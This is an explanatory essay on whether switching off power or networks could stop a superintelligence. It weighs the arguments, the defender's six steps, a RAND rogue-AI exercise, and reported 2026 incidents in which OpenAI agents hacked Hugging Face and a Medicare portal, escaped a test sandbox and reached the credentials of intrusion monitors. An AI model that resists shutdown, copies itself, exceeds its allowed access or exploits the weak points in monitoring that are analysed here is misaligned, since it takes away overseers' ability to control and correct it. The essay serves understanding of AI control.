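# Would a simple countermeasure defeat a superintelligence? How to judge the weak point in a more capable planner's plan

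## The claim that a superintelligence could simply be switched off, and the dispute over it

A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including planning. It would surpass every human in science, engineering, persuasion and strategy, as chess programs already do in chess alone. Nobody has built one, though several companies are trying. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that people might lose control of it, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

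A common answer to that worry is that people can cut the electricity to the computers AI runs on. Other versions propose cutting the internet connection or the supply of chips. The idea is older than the term "artificial intelligence", and people who have thought hard about it still disagree on whether it is common sense or a serious mistake.

Definitions of superintelligence differ. *Takeover Not Required*, a single-author essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines it as a system that substantially surpasses humans in all intellectual capacities. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants AI developers to stop before they build such a system. A bill that Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US House in September 2026 covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields. The bill also covers AI that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering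 humanity, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports. That addition may suit a law, but it is a poor starting point for asking whether people could stop a superintelligence, because it assumes part of the answer.

### Terms

A countermeasure is an action people take to stop or disable an AI system, such as cutting its power or its network connection. The everyday model is the emergency switch on a factory floor. In Peter Hall's Scientific American article *What even is an AI kill switch?* (September 2026), Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI says that one big switch stops all the machines in a factory, but that for AI the switch is more "an aspiration than a reality".

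A single point of failure is a part whose loss alone makes the whole plan or system fail, like the only bridge to an island. Engineers look for such parts to remove them. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the discovery of one a "devastating criticism" of a software design, and adds that engineers routinely plan for somebody pulling the power supply on some of their machines. Ordinary commercial systems are therefore harder to unplug than a laptop, for reasons unrelated to hostile AI.

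A route is one way a planner could reach its goal. A commuter who can take either the train or the tram has two routes to work. If both run off the same substation, the substation is a shared dependency, meaning that every available route needs it, and having the tram as well as the train gives no protection when it fails. A commuter who also owns a bicycle can still get to work. Much of the dispute about switching off a superintelligence is over whether all its routes would depend on something people could switch off.

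A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. A takeover is an AI system gaining lasting control over human affairs, and it does not require human extinction. Similarly, after a company takeover, the staff still come to work, but somebody else decides what the company does. A takeover also does not have to involve force. The MIRI essay predicts that people will willingly hand control of the economy and infrastructure to AI systems because the systems do the work better. The essay's title uses "takeover" only for a hostile seizure, but the definition here also covers lasting control that people gave away.

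### Turing's remark

The idea of switching off a machine more intelligent than people goes back at least to Alan Turing, the British mathematician and computing pioneer. In a BBC radio talk of 15 May 1951, "Can Digital Computers Think?", he said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, and he imagined people keeping such machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments".

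Turing used the phrase as part of a concession, saying that even if people could control the machines this way, they ought to feel greatly humbled as a species. Writers often cite it as though he had proposed a safety measure. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic*, reads the remark as a joke with a good deal of common sense in it. In another broadcast that year, Turing said that one should expect the machines to take control at some stage, so neither side of the dispute can easily cite him for support.

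*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an essay replying to several well-known sceptics, summarises their objection as "Just turn the computer off, bro". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), answers that a superintelligence would already have thought of the off switch.

### The two positions

Critics of the off-switch claim start from the difference in planning ability. *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligent adversary knows its own vulnerabilities, and people's, better than people do, and plans accordingly. If people can see that the system depends on one data centre, the system can see it too, and sooner. It then has every reason to behave well until it has removed that dependence, perhaps by running smaller copies of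 itself on stolen computers or by finding a government willing to host it. After that, shutting down the data centre would make little difference. Proponents of this argument do not specify which route the system would take, and do not think they need to.

A superintelligence would need a motive to resist being switched off. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) restates the usual account of that motive with a machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee. The machine can't fetch coffee when it is off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even if it has no fear of death. The same paper also considers giving an AI the goal of being shut down, which suggests that resistance to shutdown depends on the AI's goal. That proposal has its own problems. For example, such a system might launch other powerful AI systems to make sure that it was shut down.

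The best argument for the switch accepts that a superintelligence would out-plan people and would get around any obstacle that has a way around it. But it would still need electricity, cooling, working chips and replacements for worn-out parts, and at present people run the power stations, build the chips and do the repairs. Better planning can help it find a spare transformer only if one exists. However many plans it has, if they all depend on the same fragile infrastructure, people who can withhold that infrastructure can stop the system, or slow it down enough to gain time for other measures. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, made the underlying observation to Hall that a great many things require being "in the physical world".

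Both sides of the dispute can accept that a superintelligence would be the better planner and that it would start out on machines that people maintain. They disagree about whether there is anything that every route to its goal needs, that people can take away, and that the system could not replace or protect in time.

Public debate seldom gets this far. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) features MIRI's Aaron Scher, who expects superintelligence built with current methods to go catastrophically wrong, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks the risk of an unstoppable takeover is overblown. LeCun worries more that a few organisations will control AI and, through it, what people read and hear. That concern may well be sound, but it has no bearing on whether a superintelligence could be switched off.

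### Three questions that run together

People who argue about the off switch are often answering different questions:

- Can people switch off the AI systems that exist today?
- Could people switch off a superintelligence that was working against them?
- Could a superintelligence survive without people?

Today's AI systems can usually be switched off, provided that somebody knows where they are running. The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has said most AI labs have ways of pulling the plug. In NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, an AFP report, the computer-security professor Nicolas Papernot explains that whoever deployed an AI agent, a program that can act with some autonomy, can stop it by denying it computing power. He makes an exception for an agent that has spread a worm, malware that copies itself from machine to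 machine, because people would then have to interrupt all the copies simultaneously, device by device. Vermeer similarly told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", but that a worldwide one is close to impossible.

People who are able to switch a system off may also be unwilling to. Vermeer pointed out that a shutdown loses the system's owner money and competitive position, so the owner has an incentive not to use a switch even where one is easy to build. The MIRI essay describes a historical example. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting all electric power for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected to the lost production and the danger to life, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of the lights. An emergency would give people a stronger reason to act than a tribute does, but they would first have to agree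 that there was an emergency.

The AI Kill Switch Act, announced in July in Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It covers only systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. Just before the bill was introduced, an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, in a breach that began during a test of an unreleased model.

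None of this settles what would happen with a superintelligence. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats shutdown as relatively straightforward for AI systems that stay inside data centres, and as possibly infeasible for one that has spread widely across personal computers. The easy answer for today's systems therefore carries over only if a superintelligence stays put, which is the very thing its critics doubt. *Can't we just unplug it?* lists six properties that make any system hard to switch off:

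- It gains power faster than people can react.
- People fail to notice its power or the harm it is doing.
- It has no single point of failure.
- Other things that people value depend on it.
- It can defend itself.
- It copies itself or otherwise expands.

The essay holds that any one of these may suffice if there is enough of it. Developers already have commercial reasons to supply some of them, especially reliability. Others, such as concealment and self-defence, seem more likely to come from a system that pursues them for its own ends.

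The researcher Ajeya Cotra uses the term self-sufficient AI for AI systems and machines that could maintain and expand themselves with no human labour. A system short of this is not necessarily at people's mercy, because people may also depend on it. A very large bank cannot operate for a day without its staff and depositors, yet a government may find that it cannot close the bank without wrecking much else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom said in a TED talk that shutting off an AI system is not so easy once people have grown dependent on it, as IBTimes UK's *AI expert Nick Bostrom* reports. A system could complete a takeover while it still needed human workers, so long as they kept working.

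A system that could one day do without people might still be easy to stop this year. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes how an AI system could gradually lower its exposure to shutdown by moving industrial capacity to places that people do not control, in that paper's case off the planet. Any answer about whether a system depends on people therefore needs to specify the date it applies to.

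### A hole in one story

Much of the argument relies on scenarios. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a well-known one in which an AI system improves itself, prepares in secret and then acts openly. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary, outlines a last phase that may begin with the system killing people to remove opposition. Readers of such scenarios look for a step that would fail and often find one, such as a secret factory that might be detected through its electricity use.

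The critics claim that for any single countermeasure people could carry out, the system has some route past it. A scenario supplies one such route. Showing that a countermeasure blocks that route does not refute the general claim, because the system might have another, just as a burglar stopped by a locked front door might get in through a window. To refute the claim, a sceptic has to show that some countermeasure people could carry out blocks every route, for example by finding something that all the routes depend on and that people can remove.

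If many writers independently produce takeover scenarios that all fail because the power stations need repair, the pattern is evidence that such plans share a dependency. A single failed scenario is weak evidence, and ten that fail at ten different points are not much better, since a planner with ten routes needs only one that works.

The general claim lends little support to any particular scenario. Burglars can get into most houses, but that doesn't make it likely that one will enter a given house through a given window on a given night. Each added detail is one more thing that has to go right, so a detailed scenario is less probable than the general claim it illustrates. Someone who answers every objection with "it would find another way" is now defending the general claim instead of the scenario, and the general claim needs reasons of its own.

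The general claim also covers only one countermeasure at a time, and people could use several together. A system might be able to get past either a power cut or a network shutdown alone and still fail if people used both at once.

The MIRI essay argues that optimists confuse what could happen with what one should expect to happen. According to the essay, people could shut everything down in time, but there is no reason to predict that they would. The same distinction applies to the claim that a superintelligence could slip past every obstacle. This is possible, but expecting it requires evidence about the actual obstacles and the actual routes past them.

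The first step in weighing that evidence is to define what a countermeasure must achieve to count as working. The next steps are to consider how to reason about a planner whose moves nobody can predict, and then the arithmetic of many routes and shared dependencies. Chess and Go give some measure of how far skill makes up for a material handicap. All of this helps in judging large-scale proposals, such as shutting down the internet, and in examining what an AI system needs from infrastructure that people run and whether that dependence gives them the power to stop it.

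## What a countermeasure has to achieve before it works

A plan can have a fatal weakness and still succeed if nobody exploits it in time. Anyone who argues that people could stop a superintelligence therefore has to show both that its plan has a single point of failure and that people would see this weakness, agree on what to do about it and act soon enough.

### Two armies on a few roads

Two military plans had much the same weakness and opposite results. In May 1940 Germany sent most of its tanks through the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills in Belgium and Luxembourg. The leading tank group had roughly 40,000 vehicles and only four roads. Its columns jammed, and the queue stretched back into Germany. French reconnaissance pilots reported the columns, but their commanders expected the main attack farther north and gave the reports little weight. Allied bombers mostly went elsewhere. The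 Germans crossed the river Meuse at Sedan on 13 May. The Allies bombed the temporary bridges there the next day, but by then the Germans had ringed them with anti-aircraft guns, and the British lost about half the bombers they sent. France signed an armistice in June.

In September 1944 the Allies tried their own advance along a narrow line, Operation Market Garden. Airborne troops landed in the Netherlands to seize several bridges, and a ground force set out to drive about 100 kilometres to them along essentially one road. The most distant troops, at Arnhem on the Rhine, could hold out alone for only a few days. The Germans blew up one of the bridges on the first day and later cut the road behind the leading tanks more than once. The tanks never reached the bridge at Arnhem. Of the some 10,000 men who fought at Arnhem, fewer than 2,500 escaped back across the river.

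Market Garden had problems besides the road, including poor radios, bad weather and German tank units near Arnhem. Nobody can know whether bombing the Ardennes roads would have stopped the advance in 1940. Still, the French had aircraft and sightings but misread the sightings until it was too late, while the Germans in 1944 had troops within reach of the road and quickly understood its purpose.

The German planners of 1940 knew that the roads were a risk, and they accepted it. A superintelligence might do the same, because its plan could still work if each weak point lasted for less time than people needed to find it and act. But some weak points last much longer than a traffic jam. If a system needs power stations for years, people have years to use that need against it, and they already know where the power stations are.

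### The defender's six steps

To stop an AI system, people have to do six things:

1. Notice that something is wrong.
2. Identify what is causing it.
3. Agree to act.
4. Reach every copy of the system that could carry on without the others.
5. Act fast enough, before the system has done the harm or put itself out of reach.
6. Keep the system off.

A trained AI model is a set of files, and anyone who has the files and enough suitable computers can run it. Closing one data centre therefore does not stop a model that also runs elsewhere. A shutdown can also fail for ordinary reasons, such as when an owner who is losing money restarts the system before anybody has fixed the fault. However, a countermeasure may not need to be permanent. A two-month halt is enough if it gives people time to find and secure the remaining copies.

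A countermeasure can look sound at every step and still have little better than an even chance of working, because the planner needs only one of the six steps to fail. If each step has a 90% chance of success once the steps before it have succeeded, the chance of completing all six is 0.9⁶, or 53%. At 70% a step, it falls to 12%. For a 90% chance overall, every step would need a better than 98% chance of success.

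Nobody has measured the real probabilities, so the calculation is only as reliable as the estimates it uses. It is also easy to misuse against either side.

### How the sum can mislead

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, named the "multiple-stage fallacy", a common way of making something look impossible. Someone splits an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies, without asking how likely each stage would be if the earlier ones had already happened. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump even odds at each stage, which made his overall chance about 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year. One result cannot prove a 2% forecast wrong, but the reasoning was visibly flawed because a candidate who had won the early primaries would no longer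 be the long shot people had in mind in August.

Multiplying the probabilities of the stages is valid, because the probability that A and B both happen is the probability of A times the probability of B *given A*, and this rule extends to any number of stages. The mistake is to estimate the later probabilities without considering what we would have learned from the earlier stages.

The difference can be large for the defender's six steps. Suppose that half of all possible futures are well prepared, with good monitoring and a rehearsed plan, and that each step succeeds 95% of the time in those futures and 45% of the time in the rest. The average chance of success at each step is 70%, as in the calculation above, but the chance of completing all six is now 37%, about three times the earlier 12%. For defenders who had already completed three steps, the odds would be about nine to one that they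 were in a prepared world, and their chance of completing the next step would be about 90%.

A later step can also be less likely to succeed given that the earlier steps succeeded. People who notice a problem late have less time for everything that follows. A system that sees people preparing to act may start copying itself, which makes it harder to reach every copy.

Some steps may also be optional. For example, an engineer can disconnect a misbehaving machine without knowing why it misbehaves. If a countermeasure doesn't require identifying the cause, that step should be left out of the sum.

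All of this applies to the planner too. A rogue AI capable enough to escape unnoticed is probably also capable of earning money, and it may not need helpers at all. A sceptic would therefore probably underestimate its chances by assuming that it has to escape, hide, earn money, obtain computers, recruit helpers and defend itself, giving each step a 50% chance and multiplying to get less than 2%. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* observes that such arguments persuade because people find moderate probabilities reasonable, so a long list of slightly low guesses makes almost anything look impossible. The post also describes the reverse error, where listing many alternative ways for an event to happen makes it look too likely.

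The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. It works in the opposite direction from the multiple-stage fallacy. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who described it, asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Poland *and* relations to break off. The second group gave higher estimates, even though relations break off in every case where both things happen. The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made it easier to believe.

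This error makes detailed takeover stories and detailed rescue stories seem more likely than they are. "An engineer spots odd traffic at midnight, wakes the head of security, and by dawn the data centres are dark" is easier to picture than "people stop the system in time", but less probable. A reader can guard against both fallacies by first estimating how likely the outcome is without the details, then asking whether the outcome requires each added detail and how likely that detail would be if everything before it had happened.

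### What makes the steps hard

Each of the six properties that Oliver Sourbut lists in *Can't we just unplug it?* makes particular steps harder. Rapid growth and concealment make it harder to notice the problem, which is the first step, and to complete the later steps quickly. Sourbut treats these difficulties as linked, because early warning can make up for slow reactions, as when astronomers spot a meteorite well in advance, and quick reactions can make up for a missed warning, as when somebody escapes a flash flood. People may fail to see that a system has become powerful, or they may know that it is powerful but not see that it is doing harm. Sourbut adds that watching a system's behaviour cannot give a general guarantee about it unless people also understand how it works inside, and for today's AI models they mostly do not.

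Reaching every copy of a system is harder when it has no single point of failure, because people have to find all its parts and then disable each one. Sourbut says he does not know how to mitigate this.

It is harder to agree to switch off a system when people depend on it for their livelihoods or comforts, because those who would be hurt have a reason to resist. Sourbut asks who the "we" is in "can we unplug it?" He expects this obstacle to appear before the others, and suggests that emotional attachment to AI systems may matter as much as money.

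He uses "self-defence" to include persuasion and legal protection as well as weapons, and the system can deter people with a threat it never carries out. Expansion affects almost every step. Copies can serve as spares and make repairs, and exponential growth is easy to overlook until it is too fast to catch.

The list omits motive by design. It also gives no probabilities, so it can show where a countermeasure might fail but not how often.

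Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares are more definite about which steps would fail. In the online material for their 2025 book If Anyone Builds It, they first point out that switching off a phone does nothing to an AI system in a company's data centre, and that companies are reluctant to turn off a source of revenue. They also claim that when tests have shown AI models planning to steal their own weights (the files that make up a trained model), the companies have found reasons to dismiss each case, for instance that the model was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was contrived. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if this continues, only the models' lack of ability will prevent an escape.

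The claim that companies explain warnings away is independent of the argument that a superintelligence would hide its plans until it had removed its own weak point. Nobody can yet test the argument about concealment directly, because it depends on what a future system could do. The claim about companies concerns how people behave, so the events of 2026 are relevant to it.

### An exercise at RAND

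RAND has tried out the middle steps with people who might have to take them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from the spring of 2025. Each two-hour run put 11 to 14 people in the roles of the US President's senior national-security advisers. About a third of the players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

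In the first turn, the players learn of a huge cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The attack worked through driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. Similar attacks are under way around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss what to advise. The second turn is set a week later, after the government has confirmed that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows what they are trying to achieve.

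In every run, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks before it spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess would have done harm as well as lost time. The players also identified actions that defenders could take before they knew who was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

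Once they knew the cause, the players in all four runs wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They thought the government had little ability to shut down machines such as robots and vehicles. Private companies, some of them foreign, make and run most of these machines, and the players did not know which to shut down first. One group pointed out that the attackers had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks that people would need to coordinate a shutdown. In two runs the players considered how the public might respond, and could not agree whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines themselves.

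Many players thought an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible because it had spread so far. This is weak evidence about a real system, since the exercise's designers decided how far it had spread. They also decided that the true cause would emerge after a week, so the exercise cannot show how long it would take to identify the cause of a real incident. The exercise is better evidence about the people who would have to respond. Experienced officials and analysts, facing a scenario set only 12 to 18 months ahead, found that they had no plan for a targeted shutdown and did not know what they could switch off.

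### How long people took in 2026

The breach at Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and data, happened about nine months after RAND published these results. The OpenAI agents responsible were far from superintelligent. They were trying to do well on a hacking test and had no known aim of avoiding shutdown. Still, the timing shows how long the defender's steps can take in practice.

On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents, but on-call staff decided that they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage in one of OpenAI's systems. The company withdrew the access the agents had gained and repaired the flaw, but this kept them off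 for less than a week. By 8 July they had found a new way to communicate with one another, according to software developer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents went from a first foothold to administrator control over several groups of the company's servers in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and said that autonomous AI agents had carried it out. OpenAI then asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 19 July, OpenAI staff found that agents had broken into OpenAI's own internal systems, and the next day they asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them. OpenAI realised only then, a week after the intrusion had ended, that the attackers were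 its own agents.

Hugging Face was quicker. Its security team noticed a large number of simultaneous attempts and soon saw that no ordinary human attacker was behind them, the company's co-founder Thomas Wolf told a conference in Helsinki, the Finnish outlet ETN reports in *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. The commercial AI models that the team tried to use for its analysis refused to process the attack material because of their safety restrictions. This delayed the defenders, who had to switch to an openly available model that they could adapt.

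Hugging Face could cancel the stolen credentials without knowing whose agents had used them. Its defenders skipped the search for a culprit, which counts against any calculation that treats all six steps as compulsory. But cancelling the credentials protected only Hugging Face. On 19 July, three days after the public disclosure, the agents were still moving through OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the tool that monitored for intrusions, as Axios reports. When an attacker can get at the monitoring, the chance of noticing the next intrusion depends on how the last one went, and a single figure for "noticing" leaves out that dependence.

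In the second incident, the delay lasted months. Early on 19 June, Canberra time, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September they emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff first saw the email nearly 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) compiles these dates from documents that a minister released on 23 November.

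Twelve weeks passed between the breach and the email. Most of that time went by before anyone noticed the breach, and it took almost another month for anyone outside the company to be told. Neither delay required much skill from the agent. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent read patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access. A system that intended to keep its access would have had those twelve weeks to use it.

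### What did stop the agents

Ordinary measures stopped the July activity once people understood what was happening. Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials. OpenAI began doing the same in its own systems on 19 July, and later paused some of its training for two weeks. Because OpenAI ran the agents itself, it could stop them by ending the runs and did not have to search other people's computers for copies. According to the published accounts, reaching every copy, which many people consider the hardest step, was among the easier ones, and the difficulty came earlier, in noticing the activity and deciding that the signs were serious.

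Both sides can cite this episode. The decision on 27 June to let the test continue is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares would have predicted. The pause in training counts against the stronger claim that companies will not switch off something valuable, although it came only after the damage and the embarrassment. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI also admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. A sceptic can therefore argue that better monitoring would have greatly shortened the delay without any need to outwit anybody. That seems right for agents like these, but it is less reassuring about a system that knows what the monitoring looks for.

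For Medicare the answer is that nobody stopped the agent. It did what it did, and people found out afterwards.

OpenAI has since written that safeguards need to operate "at the speed of the AI agents themselves", and in August it adopted a rule meant to keep staff from hesitating over whether to pause training. Under the rule, described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), automated monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run immediately. This makes pausing the default, whereas staff on 27 June needed a reason to stop.

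The new safeguards were tested a month later, on 20 September, when an agent got out of its restricted test environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. The attorney general sued on 16 November, and no court has ruled on the allegation. If the allegation is accurate, OpenAI had cut its detection time from weeks to minutes, but responding still took twice as long as the new rule appears to allow. Two hours is also a significant part of the 13 hours that the July agents needed to take over servers at Hugging Face.

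California also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, when it had publicly reported 27 such incidents. The larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. OpenAI's spokesman told NPR that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Even a complete count of known incidents would be an incomplete basis for estimating how often people notice in time, because it would omit the incidents nobody noticed. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed at the parliamentary inquiry that the Medicare breach might have stayed undiscovered without the company's own email.

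## Predicting a planner more capable than oneself

The OpenAI agents of 2026 had no known aim of staying switched on. A superintelligence might have that aim, and nobody can list in advance what it would do to achieve it. The main argument against simple countermeasures does not depend on such a list, because it starts from the fact that people can sometimes be confident about who will win without knowing how.

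### The result without the moves

Elo ratings measure chess players' strength, and the difference between two players' ratings gives their expected scores against each other. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* puts the highest rating a human has ever reached at 2882, by Magnus Carlsen, and the best programs at more than 3600. For a gap of 718 points, the standard formula gives the human an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(718/400)) per game, or about 1.6 points from 100 games, counting a draw as half a point. This figure is rough, since programs earn their ratings mostly by playing other programs, but it lets us forecast the result without predicting any move.

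A planner's greater skill makes its moves hard to predict but the result easy to predict. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not foresee its moves, but they knew that it would try to win. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had the same difficulty when he tried to write about a mind greater than his own. His editor rejected the story and told him that no one could write it.

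Yudkowsky generalised the point to any planner better than the person thinking about it. *Vingean uncertainty* describes how we become less sure of what such a planner will do but more sure of the outcome. It illustrates this with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. RandomBlue then picks a move at random, using your probabilities. On any single turn, you assign the same probabilities to both players' moves, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

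If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something better than the move you thought best, whereas RandomBlue has probably picked a bad move at random. Your confidence about the result therefore comes from knowing how the player chooses its moves, which you can know even if you can't predict the moves.

Suppose somebody hears of a superintelligence's plan and notices within five minutes that it would fail if people cut the power. A much more capable planner has probably noticed this too. As with a surprising move by Deep Blue, the observer is more likely to have misunderstood the plan than to have found a mistake. The inference is weaker when a flaw takes special knowledge to find. A technician who has repaired the same substation for twenty years may know something about it that no document records.

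What we can predict also depends on what the planner can do at all. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that the program won't reach out and upset the board. *Vingean uncertainty* makes another exception for very simple, closed domains. People already know the best way to play noughts and crosses, so greater intelligence cannot improve on it. The real world is neither simple nor closed, but some parts of it are simple enough to allow confident predictions, such as that a computer without a source of electricity will not compute.

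### The argument and its premises

Russell supplies the planner's reason to care about the switch. The full argument then runs as follows:

1. The system has a goal, and it will fail to achieve that goal if people switch it off.
2. It therefore has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, whatever the goal is.
3. It plans much better than people do, so it will think of any countermeasure that occurs to them easily.
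4. It will therefore have taken steps against that countermeasure before they try it.

Russell compares the advice to "just switch it off" with telling someone to beat AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best Go players, by putting stones on the right squares. The advice is correct, but AlphaGo is also placing stones, and it chooses its moves to counter the player's.

For the conclusion to follow, four premises have to hold:

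- The system is far more capable than its opponents at planning in the real world.
- Shutdown would frustrate its goal.
- It has enough information about the countermeasure and about its own situation.
- It has at least one workable way around the countermeasure, and time to use it.

A superintelligence by definition far outperforms the best humans at nearly everything, so the capability gap may seem guaranteed. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, objects that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, but this has not helped them much. That seems a sufficient answer. The harder problem is that people may have to deal with a system that falls well short of the definition. A system that plans slightly better than the best individual strategist could still overlook something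 that a few hundred specialists with good software would find.

Yann LeCun has argued that shutdown wouldn't matter to an AI system because AI systems will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell answers that a goal is enough without the instinct, since a machine can't fetch coffee if it has been switched off. His argument works for goals that take a long time or have no end, but not for every goal. A system whose only aim is to finish a report by noon loses nothing if somebody cuts the power at one o'clock.

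In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace adds that resistance takes effort. She would like some good romance, and controlling the universe would probably help, but it would take so much effort that she never considers it. She is writing about takeover, which would require a great deal of effort. Getting around an off switch might require far less from a capable system, so her point is less reassuring here.

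The premise about information deserves more attention than it gets. AlphaGo sees the whole board, whereas a planner in the real world has to find out where the switches are. Much of that information is public, including the locations of power stations and long discussions of plans for switching off AI on the internet, where developers collect text for training their models. A countermeasure that people kept secret would be harder to plan around. Nick Bostrom's list of control methods includes the tripwire, a trigger that shuts a system down automatically if it becomes too dangerous. Better reasoning cannot locate a tripwire if nothing the system can observe gives evidence of where it is. The system might guess that a tripwire exists and behave well for that reason, which would benefit its owners while it lasted. Secrecy also makes things harder for the defenders, because it is difficult to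 rehearse a measure that almost nobody may know about.

### Seeing a weakness and removing it

The two sides disagree most over the premise that a way around the countermeasure exists. A chess program in a hopeless position usually detects the coming checkmate before its human opponent does, but it still loses because no legal move prevents it. If it starts with enough pieces missing, it will lose to a competent player however well it plays.

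Suppose again that an outsider notices what looks like a fatal flaw in a superintelligence's plan. There are several possible explanations:

- The outsider has misunderstood the plan, and the flaw is not there.
- The planner saw the flaw and has a way around it.
- The planner saw the flaw, could not remove it and went ahead regardless.
- The planner missed the flaw.

The planner has superior foresight, so it probably noticed the flaw, but that foresight is much weaker evidence that it could remove the flaw. "It would have thought of that" is therefore a good reply to a sceptic who expects to surprise the system, but not to one who expects the system to be unable to fix the flaw.

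Critics of the off switch answer that such a planner would wait until its plan would work, so one that has started to act has presumably dealt with the flaw. This reply is strong when the planner loses little by waiting, but it may lose a great deal. Developers release new models every few months and retire old ones. Suppose a system gives itself a 10% chance of escaping this month and no chance once a successor has replaced it. If its goal depends on escaping, its best choice is to try now, even with a 90% chance of failure. A rival AI system with a conflicting goal could also give it reason to act early. So a superb planner might knowingly make an attempt that people can defeat.

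### Foresight in a chaotic world

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that AI may come to exceed people at many kinds of thinking. They doubt that this will help much with long-range strategy, because uncertainty grows the further ahead anyone predicts, until the most sophisticated forecast is no better than a rule of thumb. Complex weather models, for example, beat simple ones by a wide margin over days, but the margin disappears over longer periods.

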